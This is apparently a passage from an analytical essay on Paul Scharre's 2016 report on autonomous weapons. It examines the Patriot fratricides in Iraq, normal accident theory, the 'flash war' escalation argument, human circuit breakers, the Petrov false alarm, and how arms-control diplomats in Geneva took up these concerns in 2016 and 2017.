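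Perrow's best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and caused it to shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve that someone had left closed blocked their water, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core stayed hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should have, but then stuck open, and its indicator light also failed.

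This all took thirteen seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. The operators had controls that could have ended the accident much sooner, but they did not know what was happening, and some of their actions made it worse. An off switch on a weapon likewise does not help if the crew has not realised they should use it.

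Software is another source of hidden faults. Scharre cited estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates 2,000 to 10,000 errors would remain. Most would probably be harmless, but testers cannot try every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones.

Normal accident theory is less useful for predicting when an accident will happen. If each use of a weapon has a probability *p* of causing an accident, the chance of at least one in *k* independent uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a one-in-a-million fault, that is about 0.1 percent after a thousand uses and 63 percent after a million. An accident is "inevitable" if the weapon stays in use long enough, but a military might retire it first. The theory is a good reason to limit the harm an accident could do, but a government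 cannot use it to judge whether to expect one in the next war.

### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Scharre's main military evidence comes from the American-led invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries there were meant to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars as HARM does. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven engagements were fratricides.

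The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Scharre dated its loss to 24 March, but the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* puts it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A second safeguard, "identification friend or foe", should then have prevented the attack. The battery sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers it. The battery received no answer, and the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

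The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment had contributed to the accident. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure and that the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working normally. The Defense Science Board described a wider problem. The identification system had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

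The operators were poorly placed to notice the mistake. They had about a minute to decide, according to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems that draws on the British inquiry.

The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, so more objects could match. The battery was also working largely on its own, without the fuller picture of the airspace that other units might have given it. By Scharre's account, it was in semi-autonomous mode, so a person had to approve the shot and did.

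On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed the radar, but nobody was killed.

The second fratricide came on 2 April, when a Patriot shot down an American F-18 and killed its pilot. The fullest account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of how its crews came to make these mistakes. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired, but the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode. Interference between radars then produced a false track, which the system identified as an incoming ballistic missile.

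The officer directing the battalion gave the order to bring the launchers to "ready". He wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that a launcher in automatic mode would fire as soon as it was ready. One launcher fired, and its interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker as it approached, and found the F-18 instead. Scharre called this last step possible but unconfirmed.

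Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives a different account in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018). He wrote that the system mistook the aircraft itself for a ballistic missile and that an operator approved the attack. In his account the operator meant to fire, whereas in Hawley's nobody meant to fire at that moment. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified and its summary contains little about the F-18. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he studied the crews directly. However, he is not a fully independent source for Scharre, because he commented on Scharre's report and Scharre wrote the preface to his.

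Both men called the losses normal accidents, but better management might have prevented at least the first. Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. An Army specialist later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events that destroyed the F-18, but people had known for years about the poor identification system and the crews' excessive trust.

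### Why identical weapons fail together

One wrong shot becomes mass fratricide only if the mistake is repeated. Scharre argued that people's differences protect them against this. One soldier may misread a situation and kill a comrade, but thousands are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Identical computers in the same situation will make the same mistake because they follow the same instructions.

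Suppose a military has a hundred weapons, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are unrelated, about one weapon fails each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the failures all come from a shared fault that affects every weapon when triggered, the average is still one failure a day, but all hundred weapons fail together on about one day in a hundred. On the other days none fail, so this fleet would look safer than the first most of the time.

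According to Scharre, the military nearly lost eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific when their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Every aircraft had the same flaw and met the same trigger at almost the same time. The flaw alone would not have made them all fail together. The interference that misled the Patriots on 2 April, for example, was local, so a battery elsewhere with the same software might have worked normally. But an enemy who hacked a whole fleet could supply the trigger everywhere at once.

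Training can also make people fail alike, which weakens the contrast between them and machines. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", a habit that psychologists call automation bias. If every crew accepts whatever its computer reports, they will all repeat the software's errors. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Differences between operators protect a military only when those operators have the knowledge, time and permission to reject what the computer reports.

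### One in ten thousand

Scharre also warned that officials may misjudge small probabilities. Told that testing had verified a weapon's chance of fratricide as 1 in 10,000, they might conclude that it was fairly safe. But such a weapon might encounter friendly forces very many times. The Defense Science Board had put the number of possible Patriot observations of friendly aircraft in Iraq "in the millions". At one error per 10,000 encounters, Scharre wrote, a major campaign could produce hundreds of fratricides.

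The arithmetic is correct. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, two million encounters would produce 200 fratricides on average, so a safety rate of 99.99 percent would be very poor. But the rate was invented, while the number of encounters came from a real war in which Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. Even one million encounters would have produced 100 fratricides at that rate, so the actual rate in Iraq was at least fifty times lower. The example shows why the number of encounters matters, but it does not estimate what an autonomous weapon would do.

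The board based its figure of "millions" on the 41,000 coalition flights and the 60 Patriot batteries. Multiplying the two gives 2.46 million, but this assumes that every flight came within view of every battery. If each flight had met only one battery, there would have been 41,000 encounters, and a 1-in-10,000 error rate would have caused about four fratricides, which is close to what happened. The invented rate could therefore be realistic if there were far fewer encounters, but then there would not be hundreds of deaths.

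The two losses may understate the danger, because people intervened after each one and a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept firing. But nobody has shown that it would have fired on friendly aircraft a hundred times more often. Scharre's broader point, that people can misjudge risks, has better support. He noted that before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

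### Were people any help?

A critic could use the Patriot cases against the argument they are meant to support, since people were in charge both times and the aircraft were still lost. Scharre replied that a person in the loop may not prevent the first mistake but can stop it from being repeated. He used his own terms loosely when he wrote that humans were "in the loop" for both engagements, since he had earlier explained that the battery that destroyed the F-18 was in auto-fire mode, which would put them on the loop.

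The record partly supports his reply. Commanders changed how the batteries operated after the loss of the Tornado, but this did not prevent the loss of the F-18, and the change itself led to the confusion over "ready". After the second loss, according to Hawley, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more fratricides, but there were also no more Patriot launches. Hawley thought it lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, because asking permission would often have taken too long.

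People had time to make these changes because there were only eleven engagements in about thirty days, or roughly one every three days. In a heavy missile attack, the batteries might have fired many times within minutes. The Patriot cases are therefore good evidence that people can stop a fault from recurring when attacks are rare, but weak evidence that they could do so fast enough to prevent a mass fratricide.

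Better organisations might also reduce the danger. Researchers call an organisation "high-reliability" if it operates dangerous technology with very few accidents, usually because its members expect failure and learn from near misses. Scharre's example was the American submarine service. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy introduced a safety programme called SUBSAFE, which covers design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the *Scorpion* in 1968, and SUBSAFE had not certified that vessel.

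Scharre doubted that militaries could copy this success. The submarine service is small and unusual, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thought it "effectively impossible" to apply the same standards to all autonomous weapons, across many forces and countries. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations, fourteen years after the fratricides. But a cautious government could give autonomous weapons only to a few well-trained units, instead of bringing its whole military up to SUBSAFE's standard. This would also reduce the number of weapons that could fail together, though it would not reduce the risk from a less careful rival.

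More broadly, Lewis judged the operational risk behind several common fears about military AI to be low, including that it will destroy the world, that nobody will be accountable for its attacks and that it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. He argued that a weapon does not act alone, because commanders plan its missions, rules limit when it may fire, and testers examine it before it enters service. If one step is unreliable, a military can compensate at another. In Afghanistan, for instance, international forces changed their guidance, planning and training so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and the forces caused fewer civilian casualties as a result.

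Lewis disagrees with Scharre less than it seems. He listed fratricide among the "serious and immediate risks" of the technology and warned about autonomous weapons that no operator can override, but he did not examine what happens when many identical weapons share a fault. His example from Afghanistan also depends on having time to study several hundred separate incidents, find out what was going wrong, and change commanders' methods. That works when mistakes come one at a time, but if one fault caused hundreds in an afternoon, the investigation would begin after the damage was done. A larger process can make such a fault less likely or keep the weapons away from friendly forces, but it cannot be relied on to stop the failure once it has started.

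### Human-machine teams

Scharre proposed that militaries keep automation but have people and machines share the work. He separated three jobs that people do when they use a weapon: operating it, judging whether an attack is right, and stopping it if something goes wrong. During the Kosovo war in 1999, one American airman did all three within seconds. He was using the camera in a bomb's nose to steer it towards a suspected Serbian radar when the picture cleared and he saw what looked like a church. Three seconds before impact, he steered the bomb into an empty field. A machine might have steered it better, but Scharre thought the judgement and the decision to abort would be much harder to automate.

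His model was C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its computers track incoming rounds and mark the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone. A person then checks that the target is real and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before authorising the shot. Scharre compared this person to a circuit breaker, because each new attack needs a new decision, so one error cannot automatically lead to the next. In 2005 the Defense Science Board had similarly called for more human oversight and control of the Patriot. The check is most useful when the person has information that the computer lacks. The Patriot unit that shot down the Tornado also had a person in the loop, but that person had little to go on besides the computer's mistaken classification.

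An enemy will also try to jam the signals between a weapon and its operator. Scharre suggested keeping people in nearby vehicles, where short-range links would be harder to jam. If these links failed too, the weapon might attack only targets that a person had already approved, but he thought it might also need permission to use limited force in self-defence. This permission could reduce losses, but it could also allow two weapons that had lost contact with their operators to exchange fire without anyone's approval. Gubrud's proposed ban on automatic return fire was meant to prevent this.

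Scharre also used chess to show that people and machines do better together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which a person plays with a computer's help. These teams, called "centaurs", could beat either people or computers playing alone, and Scharre presented them as the best players in the world. This is no longer a good example, because chess programs have improved so much that a human partner adds little, if anything, and is more likely to spoil a good move than to find a better one.

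The decline of the centaur shows that a partnership that works today may stop working as the machines improve. It does not refute the case for human control of weapons, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, while a weapon may encounter a church where its operators expected a radar. Scharre anticipated the decline in a footnote, writing that people already added nothing to very fast games and would eventually add nothing to slower ones. He compared the fast games to defence against a mass of incoming missiles, where waiting for a person could mean losing the ship or base. The human circuit breaker is therefore hardest to keep in very fast fighting, where a runaway fault would also do its damage fastest.

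## How the 2016 report gets from a market crash to a war

The term "flash war" occurs once in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, in quotation marks, on the second-to-last page. Scharre warned there that hackers, or autonomous systems reacting to each other in ways nobody had foreseen, might set off a flash war, in which the fighting would escalate too fast for people to control. His argument for this is spread across a chapter on complex systems that face an enemy, his discussion of drones, and the conclusion.

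### Five steps to a flash war

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Militaries compete, and speed is an advantage, so each side automates more to keep up with the other.
2. Rivals keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can test in advance how the two sides' weapons will affect each other.
3. A fault, a hack or an unforeseen interaction causes an attack that no government wanted.
4. The other side's weapons answer at the same speed, and the exchange grows before people can intervene.
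5. No referee can order both sides to stop.

Most of the report, including its discussion of software errors, normal accidents and the Patriot cases, supports the claim that unwanted attacks will happen. The Patriots, however, fired on their own side rather than on a rival in a crisis.

The claim about speed is well supported for missile defence, where human operators may be too slow, but less so elsewhere. Scharre thought an adversary's autonomous weapons might create more such situations. But he also wrote that in many roles a person could keep approving targets with little delay, and that it was unclear how much militaries needed fully autonomous weapons for attack. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he said that fighting at machine speed along a whole front was several decades away. That estimate may be too cautious, given how quickly the armies in Ukraine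 are adding autonomy to their drones.

His only remark on secrecy was that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. David Parnas, a computer scientist, had made a fuller argument in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against Soviet missiles. The political scientist Jon Lindsay retells it in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). The shield's programmers would have had to guess how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change them on the day of battle. Parnas observed that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

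Parnas's reasons for fearing that the shield would fail also apply to opposing autonomous weapons, which cannot be tested against each other, though he was not discussing how the shield might start a war. Trading firms keep their programs secret too, but those programs interact every working day, and their bad interactions cause small crashes that firms and regulators can study. Two countries' weapons might first interact in earnest during a crisis. Militaries can learn something from watching each other's patrols and exercises, but they have good reason to hide how their weapons would behave in wartime.

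### Would the other side's machines fire back?

Scharre gave almost no support for the claim that the enemy's weapons would respond on their own, yet this response is what separates a flash war from an accident. After a single wrongful attack, people in the governments involved can still choose to investigate, apologise, demand compensation or fight. Scharre did warn that fast enemy weapons would leave commanders and political leaders less time to analyse a situation before they reacted. That is a reason to expect people to decide hastily, but it does not show that the weapons would attack each other without human decisions.

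His suggestion that drones cut off from their operators might need permission to defend themselves could have supported a stronger case, but he did not consider what would happen if both sides gave that permission. He also did not discuss the size of each response, which determines whether an exchange grows or dies down, as the booksellers' price war showed.

The closest example of such an exchange in his report is the F-16 pilot's attack on the Patriot radar in Iraq. The pilot attacked after the radar locked onto the plane, but the decision to fire was made by a person, not a machine, and the exchange ended there.

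This gap makes it hard to say how likely a flash war is. The expected number per year is the number of unwanted attacks, multiplied by the share that set off a growing automatic exchange, multiplied by the share of those exchanges that people fail to stop in time. If there were two unwanted attacks a year, one in fifty set off such an exchange, and people failed to stop half of those exchanges, there would be one flash war every fifty years on average. If only one attack in a thousand set off an exchange, the average would be one every thousand years. These figures are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on the enemy's reply. Scharre's evidence about faults and accidents helps estimate only the number of unwanted attacks.

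### A drone on patrol in a crisis

In the report's most concrete route to war, an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol in a crisis might, without malfunctioning, destroy an enemy radar while diplomats were still close to a settlement. Better target recognition would not prevent this, because the drone would have identified the radar correctly. Scharre wrote that by sending the drone, the operators would potentially have delegated "the decision to initiate hostilities itself".

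Scharre accepted that governments might refuse to send such a drone out in peacetime, but he found it "entirely plausible" that they would do so when tension was high. The drone would put no crew at risk, could react quickly to an attack, and could defend itself if the enemy jammed its communications.

His scenario ends with the first shot, but it could become a flash war if the other side also had weapons that fired automatically. For example, one country's drone might have a rule to attack any radar that locks on to it. The other country's radar might lock on to any armed aircraft that comes within fifty kilometres, and a nearby missile battery might fire at any aircraft that attacks the radar. All three rules are defensive, and none starts a fight on its own. But when the drone comes within fifty kilometres, the radar locks on, the drone attacks the radar and the battery attacks the drone.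 This could take less than a minute, and each government could sincerely believe the other started it.

A government can avoid this by programming the drone to hold its fire unless a person has approved the target. Before any fighting, nobody would have approved one, so the drone could not start a war. The enemy might shoot it down, but no crew would die, which weakens the case for letting it shoot back. The scenario is therefore a strong argument against letting drones fire without human approval, but not evidence that a flash war is likely. Some governments may allow it anyway. Scharre noted that states sometimes take risks deliberately to deter or coerce others, and a government might want its rival to know that the drone could fire without orders.

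### Deceiving a weapon that works as designed

An enemy might also cause an unwanted attack on purpose. It could break into the weapon's software or send it false data, which engineers call spoofing. Scharre added "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour to manipulate what it does. He cited the charges against Sarao as an example from the markets. In war, an enemy who knew which signals a radar-hunting drone looked for could place a transmitter imitating them next to a hospital. The drone's software would be working as designed, so looking for bugs would not reveal the weakness.

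People might be unable to foresee some of these tricks. Scharre used an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune to show how hard it is to predict software that has learned to recognise objects in pictures. The researchers found images that looked like static or wavy lines to people, but that the software identified as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. An enemy who found similar images that fooled a weapon's software might be able to make the weapon attack things that no soldier would mistake for a target.

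Predictability therefore makes a weapon safer but also easier for an enemy to exploit. Operators need to know what their weapon will do, and rivals who understood each other's weapons could foresee some dangerous interactions. Governments could still be more open about autonomy, as Scharre urges. For instance, they could tell each other whether their weapons return fire automatically without revealing how those weapons recognise a target.

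Deception is a more likely cause of mass fratricide than of a flash war. Scharre expected enemies to try to turn autonomous weapons against their owners, which has an obvious military benefit. But few governments would want to trick a rival's weapon into attacking them, unless they wanted to look like the victim. A third country or an armed group might want to set two countries against each other, but Scharre did not discuss this.

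### The false alarm of September 1983

People can be deceived too, but they can also reject information that makes no sense. Scharre's main example was Stanislav Petrov, whom Velez-Green had also cited. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov was the officer in charge at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier. The system's computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then several more a few minutes later, five in all by most accounts.

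The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they could not see any missiles in the satellite pictures. Petrov reported a false alarm because he knew the system was new and might be unreliable, and he thought a surprise attack would be much larger. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. He was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

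Scharre concluded that a person could consider the wider context, while an autonomous system would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". He also used the incident to show how rivalry makes mistakes harder to correct. Soviet leaders had a hotline to Washington, but American officials would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one, so asking them would have helped little. If the missiles had been real, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

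Petrov is often said to have saved the world. Scharre used that phrase as a heading, but acknowledged that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported something different. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, judges that the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated". Some accounts, including the Arms Control Association's, say Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. According to Podvig, the computer had apparently already sent it up the whole chain of command to the General Staff. Petrov's later assessment helped, but the higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false without it.

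Even if Soviet leaders had believed it, they would probably have done no more than issue a "preliminary command", which would have prepared the communications system to carry a launch order without launching anything. Chatham House, a British think tank, also says Petrov's report may have prevented this command. Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before ordering a launch, and they could still choose not to retaliate.

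On this account, a slow procedure protected the world at least as much as one officer's judgement did. This is encouraging for autonomous weapons, because it shows that a government can use a fast warning computer without responding at the computer's speed. But the Soviet Union could wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack. An air-defence battery that waits for the first explosion may be destroyed before it can fire, so its commanders have much more reason to let it respond automatically.

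Podvig also describes a lesser-known incident that fits Scharre's argument better. In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the crews at the others realised that the order was a mistake. Thirty identical machines programmed to carry out such an order would presumably all have done so. The order was to raise readiness, not to fire, but human judgement kept one fault from spreading through a whole force.

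### A person as a circuit breaker

Scharre compared a person who must approve each attack to a market's circuit breaker because, in Perrow's terms, the person loosens the coupling between one attack and the next. But a market's breaker acts only after prices have started to move too fast, while a weapon that needs approval does nothing until a person approves the attack. Requiring approval is safer in that nobody has to notice a runaway exchange of fire in time to stop it, but it also delays every justified shot.

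According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), the automatic pause in May 2010 came just as the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. But it lasted only five seconds, which would not be enough time for a commander to find out who had fired at whom.

The stock exchange could also stop all traders at once. Kyle Brown, an American infantry commander, and two co-authors emphasise in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* that the exchange pulls the circuit breaker, not individual traders. A person who approves attacks controls only one side's weapons, but that may be enough to prevent runaway fighting, which takes two sides to sustain. If one country's weapons wait for approval and the other's fire only in response to attacks, the fighting can go no faster than the people who give the approval.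 One cautious government could therefore prevent a flash war without its rival's agreement. But it cannot be sure that the rival's weapons will fire only in response. If they keep attacking, it may lose its forces while its officers deliberate.

Brown and his co-authors propose a circuit breaker that would bind both sides. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too quickly, every autonomous weapon would pause or scale back its attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. They admit that this could favour an aggressor who achieved its aims without reaching the threshold. The circuit breaker would also require each government to believe that the enemy's weapons had really stopped, when it had most reason to doubt this. Scharre told Rodriguez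 in 2025 that there was still "no good way" to do in war what circuit breakers do in markets.

### How a battlefield differs from a market

Scharre conceded in 2016 that stock markets have regulators and wars do not. This difference strengthens the fear of a flash war, because regulators made flash crashes tolerable. The best reply is that enemies can restrain themselves through hotlines, mediators and ceasefires. Lindsay points out that even the world wars involved some cooperation between the two sides. But these methods take hours or days, so they might end a flash war without preventing its first exchange of fire.

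A deeper difference, according to Lindsay, is that commercial AI works well because businesses share laws, technical standards and reliable data, while in war data are scarce, goals are disputed and the enemy lies. If he is right, weapons are more likely than trading programs to behave in unexpected ways, which raises the risk of a flash war, but militaries should also find it harder to automate their operations, which lowers it. He joked that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". The spread of autonomy in Ukraine makes the joke less convincing than it was in 2023. A flash war would also not require full automation, since a few autonomous missile batteries and armed drones in the wrong place might be enough to start one.

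Another difference, as Gubrud had noted in 2015, is that markets recover, whereas the dead cannot be brought back. This makes a flash war far more serious than a flash crash. It may also be harder to stop, because buyers return once shares look cheap, whereas deaths can create a demand for revenge. But governments do not always retaliate when their people are killed. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing 290 people, Iran did not expand its war, and later that month it accepted a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire with Iraq.

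Traders also respond to the same prices, or to prices that arbitrageurs keep closely linked, so a sudden fall reaches all their programs almost at once. Weapons rely on separate sensors, and a false reading by one radar does not automatically appear on another. A mistake may therefore stay local, which gives less reason to fear a flash war. For example, the isolation of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado made its error more likely but also kept it from spreading. But militaries have a good reason to connect their sensors, and as they do so, a false reading could mislead many weapons at once. Separate sensors also mean that two enemy armies may disagree about who fired first, whereas traders can at least agree on the last price.

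Unlike trading programs, weapons run out of ammunition. Suppose an exchange starts with one missile and each salvo is twice as large as the one before. After ten salvos the two sides have fired 1,023 missiles, and most batteries would be empty. This weakens the idea of a long war that machines fight alone, but a thousand missiles could still sink a fleet or destroy several air bases. Empty magazines may also make the next decision more dangerous, because a government that has used up its air defences might expect an attack and strike first.

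The greatest difference from a market crash is that governments have to keep a war going. Someone has to reload the launchers, send more forces and refuse offers to talk. Machines might do terrible damage in an hour, but if neither government wanted a war, both could stop there. 80,000 Hours quotes Scharre as saying in the 2025 interview that, politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". By the same reasoning, an exchange of fire between machines would not determine whether a war continues.

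Leaders might not stop the fighting, because within an hour they would have lost ships, aircraft and people. They might not know that the first attack was a mistake, and they would have little reason to believe an enemy who told them so. Two governments on good terms would probably still stop. The danger is much greater between governments that already expected to fight, because each would see the exchange as the attack it had been expecting.

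## Adoption by arms control groups and diplomats, 2016 to 2017

The press first presented Scharre's 2016 report as a warning about weapons going out of control. John Markoff's article in The New York Times on 28 February, the day before CNAS published the report, opened with the danger that autonomous weapons might prove uncontrollable in real conditions, either because they were badly designed or because an enemy hacked or deceived them. Most of the report is about such failures.

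Six weeks later diplomats met in Geneva for the third CCW meeting of experts, and the coverage again had little to do with escalation. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 60 non-governmental groups that want a ban. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2016) counted at least 43 English-language articles about the meeting. Most of the headlines she listed concern killer robots, human control or the call for a ban. Only two mention global security or stability, and both come from Sri Lankan outlets reporting their government's warning. Headlines are a rough guide to what articles contain, but they show what editors expected to interest readers.

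### The phrase, the comparison and the argument

Arms control specialists mostly took up the argument behind the term "flash war", that opposing machines could interact in ways nobody intended and so start or widen a war. Fewer of them compared this with a market crash, and they rarely used the phrase itself.

Five texts give a fair sample of these two years. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, summarised its March 2016 expert meeting near Geneva in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). Wareham's report covers the CCW meeting in April. Gubrud then wrote *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich and, like Gubrud, a member of ICRAC, argued for a ban in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), published in the October issue of Arms Control Today.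 Finally, *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) is his address to the formal group that the CCW had by then set up.

| Text | "Flash war" | Market crash | Interacting machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, summary of the March 2016 meeting | No | No | Yes |
| Wareham, on the April 2016 meeting | No | No | In passing |
| Gubrud in IEEE Spectrum, 2016 | No | No | Yes |
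| Sauer, October 2016 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scharre, November 2017 | No | No | No |

The Red Cross meeting took place just over two weeks after the CNAS report came out, and one speaker there used reasoning very close to Scharre's. The speaker listed fratricide, civilian harm, unintended escalation, hacking, spoofing and "normal accidents" as risks, and said their severity would depend on a weapon's range, its time in operation, its munitions, the size of its magazine, how many were in use and how long a person needed to shut it down. These are nearly all the factors in Scharre's account of damage potential. The speaker added that autonomous weapons were already unpredictable and would become more so when they met other autonomous weapons.

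The ICRC summary does not name the speaker, but the order of the programme suggests it was Peter Asaro, who had cited the flash crash in press interviews. The summary also says the Patriot made 13 engagements, two of them fratricides. The Defense Science Board's figures add up to 11, so someone may have counted the fratricides twice.

Gubrud made the full argument in his article, warning that software agents "designed in secrecy by hostile teams" could accidentally start a war and then escalate it beyond control. He compared the risk to the military planning that preceded the First World War and did not mention stock markets, although he had a credible claim to have brought the stock market comparison to Scharre's roundtable. He traced his concern to the *Vincennes* incident of 1988, which he blamed partly on people relying too much on complex automated systems under time pressure. He and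 Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who later co-founded ICRAC, had called for a ban on "killer robots" in 2004, six years before the flash crash.

Sauer made the market comparison in only one sentence, calling trading algorithms a source of "cautionary tales". He mainly argued that nobody can train for, test or truly foresee the sequence of events when two adversaries' systems or swarms meet, and that a crisis could escalate into war.

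The phrase itself appears in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where John Borrie worked. A diagram of possible causes of failure includes "Inadvertent interactions ('flash war')", along with hacking, spoofing, jamming and "behavioural hacking". UNIDIR based the diagram on an expert meeting it held in April 2016. Scharre attended, and his report also used the term "behavioral hacking", so he is the likely source of both expressions.

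Scharre had used "flash war" for a result, a conflict spiralling out of control, but UNIDIR's diagram listed it as one of many causes of a weapon's failure. UNIDIR could do this because it had borrowed the Pentagon's very broad definition of failure, which counts "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes. Under that definition, a weapon can fail even if it has no bug or broken part.

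UNIDIR added that operators of a complex system may be unable to see a feedback loop directly and may have to infer it from its effects. If the loop lies outside their idea of how the system works, they may not look for it. The crew of a missile battery might see justified responses to enemy attacks, with no sign that each response by their own weapon was provoking the next attack.

### Why the argument suited diplomats

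Most of the debate in Geneva concerned civilians and the laws of war. The April 2016 programme gave security two sessions, on the Thursday afternoon and the Friday morning. By Wareham's account, only four states (Canada, China, India and Pakistan) spoke in the discussions that followed, compared with 22 in a single session on legal reviews of new weapons. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), an invitation to an event on the meeting's first day, said that technological, strategic and unintentional risks had received little attention. At that event Borrie (2016), in *Unintentional risks*, asked whether anyone had systematically mapped the unintentional risks.

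The legal debate had also reached a deadlock. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a French scholar who had written for his government's policy planning staff, took part in the April meeting. In *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, Jeangène Vilmer (2016) attributed the deadlock to the lack of any way to prove whether weapons that did not yet exist would obey the law. Several governments, including the American and the French, thought that autonomous weapons might respect the law better than soldiers do. Jeangène Vilmer found the ethical debate no better, because delegates appealed to "human dignity" without defining it.

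The fear of escalation gave such governments a different reason to accept limits. A state that is sure its weapons will spare civilians may see no need for a treaty to protect them. But a lawful attack on an enemy radar could still start a war that the attacking state did not want and that would harm its own people. A government can therefore accept limits out of self-interest, without agreeing with arguments about dignity or conscience.

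It also exposes a weakness in national legal reviews, which the United States and Britain preferred to new rules. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Each government reviews its own weapon but cannot review how that weapon will behave when it meets a rival's secret one. A participant at the Red Cross meeting made the related point that such reviews leave questions of international security and stability unanswered.

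Some states had reached similar conclusions independently. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, India asked in April 2015 when a state that resorted to these weapons would stop fighting, and when it would have achieved its political objective. A year later India said it saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if two equally matched sides used them. Pakistan, which supported a ban, asked whether the CCW was paying enough attention to security. The two nuclear-armed neighbours have fought several wars, so each had reason to worry about how a crisis might spread.

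The argument also influenced the official agenda. The April 2016 meeting recommended a formal group of experts and proposed that the group consider regional and global stability, the threshold for armed conflict and the risk of an arms race. These were a few items in a long list, however, and Wareham's summary of the recommendation does not mention interacting machines.

### From fratricide to strategic stability

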